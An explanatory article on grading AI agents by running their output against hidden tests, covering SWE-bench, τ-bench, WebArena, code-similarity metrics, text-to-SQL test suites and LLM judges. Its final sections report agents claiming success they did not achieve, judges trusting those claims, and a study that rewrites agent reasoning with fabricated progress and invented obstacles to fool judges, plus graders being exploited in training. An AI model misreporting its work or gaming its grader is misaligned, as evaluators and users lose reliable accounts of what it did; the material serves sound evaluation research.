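# Grading AI agents by running their output against hidden tests

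## How is an agent graded by running its output?

Execution-based grading scores an AI agent by running its output, or by inspecting what it changed, and comparing the result with an expected one. An *agent* is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. It may fix a bug in a large program, process a customer's return or post a question on a forum. Researchers collect such tasks into *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets for comparing agents. Each task needs a *grader*, a procedure for deciding whether the agent succeeded.

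A run produces a *trace*, which is the record of the agent's written reasoning, actions and observations. It also leaves the world in a final state, which may not match what the trace says. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends its run with "Your flight has been booked". The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, so an execution-based grader looks for the reservation there and ignores the message.

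A *test* pairs an input, or a starting situation, with a check on the result. The test's *oracle* supplies the correct answer for that check. It can be a number someone worked out by hand, the output of a program the graders trust, or a copy of a database in its correct final state.

This kind of grading is *black-box*, meaning that it considers only inputs and outputs. Judgels' *Managing programming problems*, the manual of a contest-judging system, defines a blackbox problem as one where the grade depends on the program's outputs for the test cases and nobody checks the source code. Black-box grading of an agent also ignores the agent's reasoning and the model's internals. OpenAI's *Trace grading*, a page of developer documentation, contrasts black-box evaluation with scoring an agent's decisions and tool calls. If an agent's job is to change a database, the changed database counts as the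 output.

### A small example

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The agent can see one test, which checks that the function returns 2 for [3, 1, 2]. The grader also has a hidden test, which checks that the function returns 4 for [5, 5, 4]. Here are two candidate programs in Python, where `xs` is the list.

| Program | Visible test [3, 1, 2], expected 2 | Hidden test [5, 5, 4], expected 4 | Verdict |
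|---|---|---|---|
| `sorted(xs)[-2]` | 2 | 5 | Fail |
| `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` | 2 | 4 | Pass |

Both programs sort the list in ascending order and take the second item from the end, and they give the same result on the visible test. The shorter one keeps repeated values, despite the word "distinct" in the task, so it sorts [5, 5, 4] into [4, 5, 5] and returns 5. The longer one first turns the list into a set, which removes the repeated 5, and returns 4.

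*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) states the general rule as it applies to contest problems: given tests (x₁, y₁) to (xₘ, yₘ), a program f counts as correct if and only if f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to m. A contest problem typically has between 25 and 100 tests, and the solver sees only a few of them.

The remaining tests are hidden so that the agent cannot tailor its program to them. In the example, a function consisting of the single line `return 2` passes the visible test. If the agent could read both tests, it could write a function that recognises the two lists and returns 2 for one and 4 for the other, without looking for a second-largest number. Because the agent cannot prepare for each hidden input individually, a program that passes the hidden tests has most likely computed its answers. Visible tests are still useful because they show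 the expected format and let the agent catch its own mistakes before it submits.

### From contest judges to agent benchmarks

Automatic judging of programs is much older than AI agents. Wasik, Antczak and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications*, trace it back to Stanford University in 1961. Texas A&M University organised the first International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) in 1970, and the International Olympiad in Informatics, a counterpart for secondary-school pupils, followed in 1989. The name "online judge" dates from 2001. The Olympiad gives partial credit, while the ICPC treats each submission as either right or wrong, an approach most agent benchmarks have followed.

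*Guidelines for Producing a Programming Contest Problem Set* (Verhoeff, Furon and colleagues, 2026; first edition 1988) tells ICPC judges to prepare a few public sample inputs and a larger set of secret ones, with the expected output for each. The secret inputs should cover ordinary cases and boundary cases, such as the smallest and largest sizes the problem allows. Several judges write reference solutions independently. They also write solutions that are deliberately too slow, which the tests must reject. If the answer is only yes or no, a program might pass by guessing, so the judges need enough separate test files to make that unlikely.

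The standard ICPC tool compares the output with the expected answer by splitting it into words and numbers, and it can accept a decimal number within a set tolerance of the expected one. If a problem has many valid answers, the judges write a special program to check them.

Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) brought this arrangement into machine learning with *SPoC*. They took problems and tests from the contest site Codeforces and built a system that translated line-by-line descriptions of a program into C++. The system could compile candidate programs and try them on the public tests, up to a fixed number of attempts, and then had to submit one final program. That program counted as correct only if it passed both the public and hidden tests. In their example of a sorting program, the public test has five different numbers, while the hidden test has eight, with one of them repeated.

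Two years later, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The model received a function's name and a description of what the function should do, often with an example or two, and wrote the body. The OpenAI researchers wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on much of the code on GitHub, where more than ten repositories already held solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. They also built a sealed environment for running the answers, since model-generated code may do damage.

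A HumanEval answer is a single function that the model writes in one go, with no tools. In 2023, SWE-bench extended the method to multi-step repairs of real software, and WebArena extended it to multi-step tasks on websites.

### SWE-bench, step by step

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts from an *issue*, a bug report or feature request that a user filed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces an issue from Django, a framework for building websites. Django checked new usernames against a pattern that permitted letters, digits and a few symbols. The pattern ended in a dollar sign, which in Python matches either at the end of the text or just before a final line break, so a username ending in a line break passed as valid. Django's developers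 replaced the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

The tests come from the same developers. Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 *pull requests*, the proposed changes through which programmers contribute to a project. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's test files. Then they ran these tests twice, once without the human fix and once with it, and recorded how each test behaved. Two groups of tests matter for grading:

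- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place. They check whether the bug is gone. A task without at least one such test did not enter the benchmark.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the fix. They check that the repair has broken nothing else.

In the Django case, a fail-to-pass test could submit a username with a line break at the end and check that Django refuses it. A pass-to-pass test could check that Django still accepts an ordinary name. An agent that made Django refuse every username would pass the first test but fail the second.

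The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. As Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, set out, the benchmark holds back the human fix (the *gold patch*), the new or changed tests, and the two lists of tests to run. The agent edits whatever files it likes, and its work leaves as a *patch*, a file listing the lines to remove and the lines to add. Grading then proceeds as follows:

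1. The grader restores the repository to its state before the human fix.
2. It activates a software environment that suits that version of the project and installs the project there.
3. It adds the developers' tests.
4. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch does not fit, the grader tries to mend its formatting and applies it again. A second failure means a score of zero.
5. It runs the test files that the human pull request touched and notes the result of each test.
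6. It looks up every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test in those results. The task counts as solved only if all of them passed.

A test that is missing from the results counts as failed. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, but some tasks have far more, with up to 1,633 fail-to-pass tests. An attempt fails if any one of its task's tests fails. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), which graded its patches through the official SWE-bench service, notes that a partial repair, a repair that breaks something else and a run that produces no valid patch therefore all receive the same verdict.

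The grader never compares the agent's patch with the human one. An agent could leave Django's pattern unchanged and add a separate check for line breaks, and the username tests above would still pass.

In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became the usual version for reporting scores. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, citing flawed tests and contamination (tasks or their solutions appearing in models' training data).

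### Checking the final state

Many agents don't produce a program that a grader could run. For example, a customer-service agent changes records, and a web agent fills in forms. The grader can instead compare the state the agent left behind with the state a correct run would leave.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) grades agents this way in a simulated shop and a simulated airline. The agent talks with a customer played by a second language model, consults a written policy, and calls functions that read or change a database. In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. Under the shop's rules, the only correct outcome is that the agent returns the bottle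 and leaves the other items alone.

The grade is r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1. r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the correct actions would produce. r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, here the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. The conversation may take any course, and the agent may look up any records. The whole database has to match, so an agent that returned the bottle but also cancelled another order would fail. This one comparison therefore serves the same purpose as both SWE-bench lists.

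The method requires each task to have only one correct final state, and Yao and colleagues put most of their effort into ensuring this. If the instructions did not name a payment method, for example, the simulated customer might choose a different card on each run, and the final databases would differ even if the agent made no mistakes. They ran each shop task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and inspected every task that it rarely or never solved. The agent sees neither the customer's instructions nor the list of correct actions, so the expected database is effectively a hidden test.

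*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sets 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a site for managing an online store. To grade a task that changes something, a *locator* fetches the relevant content through a database query, a call to the website's API or a short script that reads an element of the page. A check then compares this content with what the task requires. For example, one task is to post a question asking whether you need a car in New York. The grader finds the address of the newest post, checks that it belongs to the "nyc" forum, opens the post and checks that its text includes "a car in NYC".

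Some WebArena tasks instead require the agent to answer a question, such as which customer has cancelled the most orders. These tasks don't change any state, so the grader compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. Depending on the task, it checks for identical text, looks for certain words, or has a language model decide whether the answers mean the same thing. This part of the benchmark is closer to text matching than to execution. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) tests web agents on WebArena-Verified, a later release that it describes as having audited tasks and deterministic graders.

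State checks are still used. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) introduces UI-TAU Bench, where an agent generates a form for the user to fill in and then acts on the entries. The grader requires the final database to match the expected one exactly. The same paper describes AppWorld, an older benchmark whose tests check both that the agent completed the task and that it made no unintended changes.

### From verdicts to scores

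A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks with a passing verdict. Agents do not behave identically on every run, however, so evaluators often make several attempts at each task. Two measures summarise the results. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If an evaluator makes n attempts at a task and c of them pass, the estimates are

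pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The evaluator then averages over the tasks. An agent that succeeds on three attempts in four has a pass@3 of about 98 percent and a pass^3 of about 42 percent. The first suits a programmer who can try several patches and keep one that works, the second a shop whose every customer expects the right refund.

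Both measures assume that the individual verdicts are correct. ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025) tell contestants that "Accepted" means their submission was correct. The guidelines for judges are more careful. They say that "judgment is based on testing" and advise a review after the contest to check whether the judges accepted any program they should have rejected. A verdict can be wrong in two ways.

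| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is correct** | Correct pass | False fail |
| **Work is wrong** | False pass | Correct fail |

In the small example, a grader with only the [3, 1, 2] test would accept the incorrect program `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which is a *false pass*. A *false fail* would occur if another hidden test ran the function on [7, 7] and expected `None`. That list has no second-largest distinct number, and the task never said what to do in that case. The program `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` does everything the task asked, but the grader would reject it because it stops with an error on [7, 7].

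State checks can make the same errors. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent in τ-bench might return an item without first asking the customer to confirm. This violates the shop's policy, but the run passes because the final database matches the expected one. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite error in a WebArena task to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under 20 dollars. An agent bought a product with a 100 percent rating, but the grader marked the run as a failure because the reference answer was that the website cannot sort by rating.

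Error rates need a stated denominator. Suppose that 80 of 100 submissions are correct and 20 are wrong, and that the grader accepts 76 of the correct ones and 4 of the wrong ones. The grader has accepted 20 percent of the wrong submissions (4 of 20), but only 5 percent of the submissions it accepted are wrong (4 of 80).

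## Why run the output instead of comparing it with a reference text?

Most benchmark tasks come with a reference solution, so a grader could compare the text of the agent's output with the reference instead of running the output. This is called *surface-form matching*. Its simplest version is *exact match*, which accepts an answer only if its text is identical to the reference.

If the reference is right, exact match never accepts wrong work. However, it rejects correct work that is written differently, and almost any programming task has many correct solutions. Suppose the reference for finding the second-largest number in a list is `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`. Exact match rejects `sorted(set(xs), reverse=True)[1]`, which is equally correct because it sorts the distinct numbers in descending order and takes the second. It would also reject the reference itself if someone renamed `xs`.

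### Counting shared fragments

A less strict approach is to measure how much of the text matches the reference. The best-known measure is BLEU, introduced in 2002 to score machine translations. Such overlap scores were still the most popular way to evaluate generated code when Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) wrote *CodeBLEU*.

BLEU counts *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. In code, a token is a name, a number or a symbol. The program `sorted(xs)[-2]` has eight tokens, and its 2-grams include `sorted (` and `( xs`. The formula is

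BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + w₃ log p₃ + w₄ log p₄)

Here pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, with a repeated n-gram counted at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Each weight wₙ is normally 1/4, which makes the exponential the geometric mean of the four shares. BP is the *brevity penalty*, min(1, e^(1 − r/c)), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the candidate. Without it, a candidate with only one short matching fragment could get a perfect score. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

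The table applies BLEU to two programs, with `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` as the reference.

| Program | Hidden test [5, 5, 4] | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sorted(xs)[-2]` | Fail | 8/8, 7/7, 4/6, 2/5 | 0.69 | 49 |
| `max(x for x in xs if x < max(xs))` | Pass | 5/15, 3/14, 2/13, 1/12 | 1 | 17 |

The longer program loops through the list, keeps the numbers below the maximum and returns the largest of them. It is correct, but it shares little with the reference except brackets and the name `xs`. The wrong program matches the reference except for a missing `set` and one pair of brackets, so it scores almost three times as high as the correct one.

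### Adding the structure of code

Ren and colleagues designed CodeBLEU to correct some of these faults. They argued that code differs from prose because it has few keywords, a tree structure and a fixed meaning. Their score is a weighted sum of four parts:

CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · BLEU_weight + γ · Match_ast + δ · Match_df

- **BLEU** is the ordinary score.
- **BLEU_weight** looks at single tokens and gives the language's keywords, such as `int` and `public`, five times the weight of other tokens.
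- **Match_ast** compares syntax trees, which represent how the parts of a program nest inside one another. It is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate, ignoring the names of variables and functions.
- **Match_df** compares data flow, meaning which variables each value comes from. It first gives the variables standard names, so that renaming a variable costs nothing here.

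One example is a function that should return the mean of an array but returns the wrong variable. Its BLEU score is 95.47 and its syntax tree matches the reference's perfectly, so only the data-flow comparison can detect the mistake.

In another example, the candidate uses an undeclared variable and lacks a closing brace, so it would not compile. It still gets a CodeBLEU score of 69.73, the equally weighted average of its four parts (75.43, 74.91, 61.90 and 66.67). A correct program that differs from its reference only in the name of a variable scores higher, but still below 90. CodeBLEU ranks the two correctly, but a grader cannot tell from either score whether the program works.

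### Ranking systems and grading answers

Between 2022 and 2024, several groups checked text-similarity scores against human grades or test results. The models they used are now old, but the problem they found is in the scoring method.

In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022) had programmers rate five models' answers to 472 short Python tasks from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Each answer received about 4.5 ratings on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem). Converted to a 100-point scale, the ratings came to 60 for OpenAI's Codex and 40 for the best version of a smaller model, tranX, although both had a BLEU score of 33.

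Five models give only ten pairs to compare, so the researchers made artificial models by replacing between 1 and 30 percent of a real model's answers with better or worse ones, which brought the total to 81. They tested six text metrics, including BLEU and CodeBLEU, on every pair. When two models' scores differed by less than five points, no metric agreed with the human ratings reliably enough to meet the researchers' 95 percent standard. BLEU disagreed with the ratings in 12 percent of pairs even when the gap was between five and ten points. On a second set of tasks, which asked for code describing cards from the game Hearthstone, a gap of two points was enough for the best metrics.

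These comparisons concern whole models. To compare single answers, Evtikhiev and Sokolov thought they would need at least 15 ratings for each answer, but they do give an example of a wrong answer with a BLEU score of 48. The task was to join the strings 'a', 'b' and 'c', and a model answered `set(['a','b','b'])`, which joins nothing and has the wrong letters.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) compared text scores with test results in *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation*. Their dataset, ODEX, has 945 tasks from Stack Overflow and 1,707 human-written tests, and it covers 79 programming libraries. They scored the answers of three Codex models with five text metrics. BLEU followed the models' pass rates better than most of the other metrics, but answers that passed the tests had nearly the same BLEU scores as answers that failed. The other four metrics showed a similar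 pattern.

*On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (Le Hai, Nguyen and Bui, 2024) found the same contrast in larger projects. The study had 18 models write 355 functions from real repositories and ran an average of 99 tests on each. The models' average CodeBLEU scores had a correlation of 0.92 with their pass rates, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, but the scores of individual correct and incorrect solutions overlapped considerably. The paper notes that a missing colon hardly changes a text score but can stop a Python program from running.

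Averaging explains how both findings can hold. Suppose that correct answers score 60 on average and wrong answers 50, and that the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. A system that solves 80 percent of its tasks will average 58, and one that solves 40 percent will average 54. Over 355 tasks, chance moves each average by only about a point, so the better system almost always gets the higher average. But a grader that used 55 as the pass mark for single answers would reject 37 percent of the correct ones and accept 37 percent of the wrong ones.

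A score can therefore rank systems well but still be unsuitable for grading a single answer. Agent benchmarks have to grade every attempt, and anyone deciding whether to use a particular patch needs a judgment of that patch.

### Grading database queries

Grading by execution also needs care, and database queries are an example. In a *text-to-SQL* task, a model turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Graders have compared these queries both by their text and by their results.

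Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, measured the errors of both methods on 21 systems' answers to 1,034 questions from the Spider benchmark. Spider's official grader split each query into clauses and checked whether they matched the reference's clauses in any order, so it could reject a correct query that took a different approach. For example, a query can find the latest date in a table by sorting the dates in descending order and taking the first, or by computing the maximum. Both give the same result, but the grader rejected a query that used the maximum because the reference sorted the dates.

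The alternative is to run both queries on a database and compare the results, but the results may agree by coincidence. For example, if the question asks for everyone called Alice who is 34 or older, a query that leaves out the age condition still gives the right result on any database where every Alice is at least 34.

Zhong and colleagues reduced such coincidences by running the queries on many databases, which they chose as follows:

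1. They made variants of the reference query by changing one detail at a time, for example replacing "at least 34" with "more than 34" or dropping a condition. Each reference had 94 variants on average.
2. They generated 1,000 random databases for each table layout and planted values from the reference query, such as 34, and near misses, such as 35.
3. They kept a database if it gave different results for the reference and a variant that none of the databases kept so far could tell apart from it. This left an average of 42 databases per question.
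4. They accepted a system's query only if its results matched those of the reference on all of these databases.

The original Spider databases failed to expose 5 percent of the variants. The new ones missed less than 1 percent, and many of the variants they missed were equivalent to the reference. The researchers also examined 100 queries that their method accepted and clause comparison rejected, and found that all 100 were correct.

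They then judged the other two methods against their own, after fixing a bug that made the official grader ignore the conditions for joining tables. The percentages below are shares of all the queries a system submitted.

| Grading method | Main error | Average | Worst system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing clauses | Rejects correct queries | 2.6% | 8.1% |
| Running on one database | Accepts wrong queries | 6.5% | 9.0% |

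On the hardest questions, running queries on a single database led to 11 percent being wrongly accepted. Execution with this one weak test made more errors than text comparison, which mostly erred by rejecting correct queries. But the errors from execution were more even across systems, so it ranked the systems more accurately. The better method took 75 minutes to run all the reference queries on one processor, compared with 1.2 minutes for the original databases.

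*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) replaced random databases with a search for a small database on which the two queries give different results. The program does this by translating the queries into logical constraints. On BIRD, a newer benchmark that runs each query on one database, this check lowered the accuracy of ten text-to-SQL methods by 11.3 to 14.2 percent and changed their ranking substantially.

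Only part of this drop comes from wrong answers that the benchmark had accepted, because the reference query was often at fault. One question asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The human-written query should have excluded two codes for normal results, but a logic error made it exclude only one. By chance, it still returned the expected date on BIRD's database. All ten methods wrote queries that differed from it, so a stricter comparison with the faulty reference counts against all of them. Another question asks how many male patients met certain conditions, and one query counts patients while the other counts their examinations. Klopfenstein and colleagues consider both readings reasonable.

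Developers have begun to use such searches in training as well. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes a system that rewards a model for correct queries. Whenever a query returns the same results as the reference query, a verifier spends up to 30 seconds looking for a database, with at most two rows per table, on which the two queries return different results.

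### Text matching inside agent benchmarks

Some agent benchmarks still use text matching. WebArena, for example, uses it for tasks that end in an answer rather than a changed website. Its check for required words accepts any answer that contains them, so an agent that listed every customer would pass a question about one customer. Exact match can instead reject a correct answer because of its wording.

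*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) investigated how often this grading rejects successful work on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. An agent based on GPT 5.5 attempted every task in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without written guidance on using the websites. People then reviewed the runs that the automatic grader had failed.

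| Setting | Accepted by the grader | Successful after review | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 | 5.45 |
| 15 steps, with guidance | 49 | 61 | 7.27 |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 | 8.49 |
| 25 steps, with guidance | 51 | 63 | 7.27 |

The reviewers found 47 successful runs that the grader had rejected. If every run it accepted was also successful, the grader missed about one in five successes (47 of 239). The reviewers did not check the accepted runs, so the audit does not measure false passes. Gan and colleagues note that AgentRewardBench, an earlier study of graders for web agents, also found that rule-based grading can under-report success.

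The errors also distorted comparisons. According to the automatic grader, the agent without guidance solved six fewer tasks when it had more steps. After the review, the difference was one task. Each setting had only one run per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

Text matching caused only some of the 47 errors. Some agents gave a correct answer in an unexpected format. Others changed the website correctly but the final check missed the change, or they reached a valid result but ended the run in a way the grader could not process. The reviewers accepted harmless extra words, equivalent formats, and a different order if the task did not specify one, but they did not accept unfinished work. In one run, the agent entered the dates for a sales report and recorded substantial progress in its notes, but the run still counted as a failure because the agent never ran the report.

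### Where text matching still helps

Comparing text requires no tests, no installed software and no *sandbox* (a sealed environment for running code). Running the output can require a lot of preparation. For ODEX, Wang and colleagues hired four students to write tests, some of which had to imitate a website's reply or allow for random output. Le Hai and colleagues report that more than 99 percent of the functions collected for another benchmark, DevEval, had to be discarded because there were no suitable tests.

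Evtikhiev and Sokolov add that text scores can detect a near miss. If two programs both fail every test, one may be much easier to repair. Tests also give little information about weak models that pass almost none of them. These are good reasons to use text scores during development or in a programming language that has no test collection yet, but a high score doesn't prove that a program works.

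Text matching works best for short factual answers, such as the sums of money τ-bench looks for in an agent's messages, because there are few ways to write them. The main risk is a difference in formatting, which the task's author can control. Miyai and colleagues standardised the answer formats in WebChoreArena, and where the grader expects an exact match, they tell the agent to give only the answer.

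## Why run the output instead of judging the agent's reasoning?

An *LLM judge* is a language model that reads the task and some record of an agent's run, then answers "success" or "failure", usually with a short explanation. It needs no tests, and it avoids the main weakness of text matching because it can recognise a correct answer in any wording. The problem is that the agent wrote much of what the judge reads.

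### How a judge reaches a verdict

A trace of K steps has the form T = ((o₁, c₁, a₁), …, (o_K, c_K, a_K)), where oᵢ is what the agent observed at step i, such as a screenshot, cᵢ is the reasoning it wrote, and aᵢ is the action it took. A judge turns the trace into a verdict of success or failure. Most judges receive only part of T, because a long run can produce more screenshots than a model can process at once.

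Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built a judge called WebJudge for agents that work on live websites. It has three steps:

1. The model lists the key points of the task. For a restaurant search, these could be the location and the minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot and scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. Only screenshots that reach a set score go forward.
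3. It considers the task, the key points, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions, and gives a verdict.

WebJudge ignores the agent's reasoning and its final message. Xue and colleagues left out the final message because some agents don't write one and because it often contains false statements. WebJudge agreed with human reviewers about 85 percent of the time. Many other judges do read the agent's reasoning, which can explain why the agent took an action.

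### Where a judge is useful

Some tasks have no stable result to test. Xue and colleagues examined 650 tasks from an older benchmark of real websites and found that 47 percent were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. A rule that checks for a particular web address stops working when the site changes its addresses, but a judge can still look at the screenshots.

Other tasks have a testable result, but the test is too expensive or dangerous. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent working in a company's live system. Nobody should issue a real refund or place a real order just to grade the agent. A judge can estimate from the trace whether the action would have been right.

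An agent's trace can also show where a run went wrong, which a failed test often doesn't. It may even reveal that the agent broke a rule in a way that didn't affect the final state.

### Feedback on each step

The best evidence in favor of judging reasoning comes from mathematics. *Outcome supervision* trains a model on whether its final answer is right, and *process supervision* trains it on whether each step is right.

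*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared outcome supervision, which grades only the final answer, with process supervision, which grades each step, on school-level word problems. The two produced wrong final answers about equally often, 23.5 percent of the time with outcome supervision and 22.3 percent with process supervision. They differed more in *trace error*, which is how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. Reinforcement learning on final answers alone left a trace error of at least 12.4 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for the best process-based method.

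The rate of these trace errors is uncertain because the human raters often disagreed. The 12.4 percent figure would fall to 2.1 percent if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and rise to 22.8 percent if one rater was enough.

Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems and far more human feedback. People labelled each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. OpenAI collected 800,000 of these labels and used them to train a *reward model*, which scores solutions, to estimate the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities. A solution with step probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.30 and 0.95 scores 0.28, and the low third value points to the likely mistake.

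Lightman and colleagues generated many solutions to each problem and kept the one that a step-level reward model, trained on feedback about each step, scored highest. This solution was correct for 78.2 percent of the test problems. An outcome-level model, trained only on final answers, did worse no matter how many solutions there were to choose from. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-level model picked a correct solution 72.9 percent of the time and the outcome-level model 63.8 percent. Because the two models had different training data, the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, and the step-level model again did better.

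These results show that step-level feedback can train a better grader. But Lightman and colleagues still needed an outcome check to measure the improvement. They counted a chosen solution as correct if its final answer was correct.

An agent's steps are harder to label right or wrong than lines of algebra, because an agent that opens an irrelevant file may be exploring sensibly. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut and that researchers have to estimate it from the eventual outcome. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that a model trained to score well with a step-level grader can learn to exploit the grader's errors without reasoning any better.

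### Judges compared with experts

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested how well judges grade web agents. It used 1,302 traces from agents based on four models, working on tasks from five benchmarks. Six experts reviewed the traces and labelled each run as successful or not. When a second expert labelled some of the traces, the two agreed on success in 89.3 percent of cases.

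The researchers then compared 12 LLM judges and the benchmarks' own rule-based checks with the expert labels. *Precision* is the share of accepted runs that really succeeded, and *recall* is the share of successful runs that the grader accepted. The most precise judge, which used GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8 percent and a recall of 83.1 percent, so about three in ten of the runs it accepted had failed. The rule-based checks had a higher precision of 83.8 percent but a recall of only 55.9 percent, so they rejected nearly half of the successful runs.

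These errors led to very different success rates on WebArena, shown here in percent.

| Model behind the agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rule-based checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 64.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 50.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 18.4 |

The judge overestimated every agent, while the rules underestimated them all. Both also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts found GPT-4o clearly better. The judge usually overestimated agents on the other benchmarks too, but it underestimated two on a set of office-software tasks.

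Text matching caused some of the rules' false fails. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered Acadia National Park in a full sentence, and the rule rejected the answer because it accepted only the park's name. A check of a database or a web page would not have this problem.

When the judges passed a failed run, they had often relied on the agent's own account of what it did. In one run, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge repeated the claim. In another run, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed, but the judge accepted the run after the agent wrote that it had succeeded.

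Another test suggests that some judges make little use of the final page even when they can see it. Lù and colleagues gave a judge based on GPT-4o mini the agent's actions and reasoning. Its precision was 60.7 percent without a screenshot of the final page and 64.5 percent with one.

### Changing only the reasoning

In *Gaming the Judge*, Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of an agent's reasoning on a judge's verdict. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the reasoning in 800 traces from web agents on 659 tasks, while keeping every action and observation the same. Nine models that can process images served as judges. Rewriting the reasoning could not turn a failed run into a successful one, so a reliable judge would have kept its verdict.

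The researchers tried five kinds of rewriting. Two changed only the style:

- *Competence boosting* made the agent sound confident and in control.
- *Reflective reasoning* made it sound slow and careful.

The other three added misleading content:

- *Progress fabrication* described successful steps that had not happened.
- *Environment blaming* invented obstacles, such as a slow page, to excuse the agent's behaviour.
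- *Task reinterpretation* described the goal in a way that made the agent's actions seem to fulfil it.

In one task, the agent had to find a hot-spring package in Beppu, Japan, from March 30 to April 2, 2025, but it clicked on March 31 as the check-in date. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, identified the error and failed the run. In the rewritten trace, the reasoning for that step claimed that the agent had selected March 30 and that the system had confirmed the date. The judge passed this version, even though the trace still showed the click on March 31. A program that read the selected date from the website would have found March 31 in both cases.

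Changes in style typically raised the false-pass rate, the share of failed runs that a judge accepted, by 5 to 10 percentage points. Reflective reasoning had the smallest effect. Fabricated progress had the largest, adding 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. The paper's headline figure, a rise of up to 90 percent, is relative to the original rate. GPT-4o accepted about 29 percent of failed runs before the rewriting and 56 percent after it. Stronger judges also made more errors after the rewriting. Environment blaming added 7.5 points for o4-mini, more than doubling its false-pass rate.

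Khalifa and colleagues then told the judges to rely on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly. The table shows how much this warning helped against fabricated progress.

| Judge | False-pass rate on original traces | Rise without warning | Rise with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.4% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.6% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
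| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 41.9% | 36 points | 32 points |

They also tried a *rubric*, a list of requirements for the judge to check, adapted from WebJudge. It helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning. Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments also reduced the errors, as did having the judge reason for longer, but none of these methods removed them.

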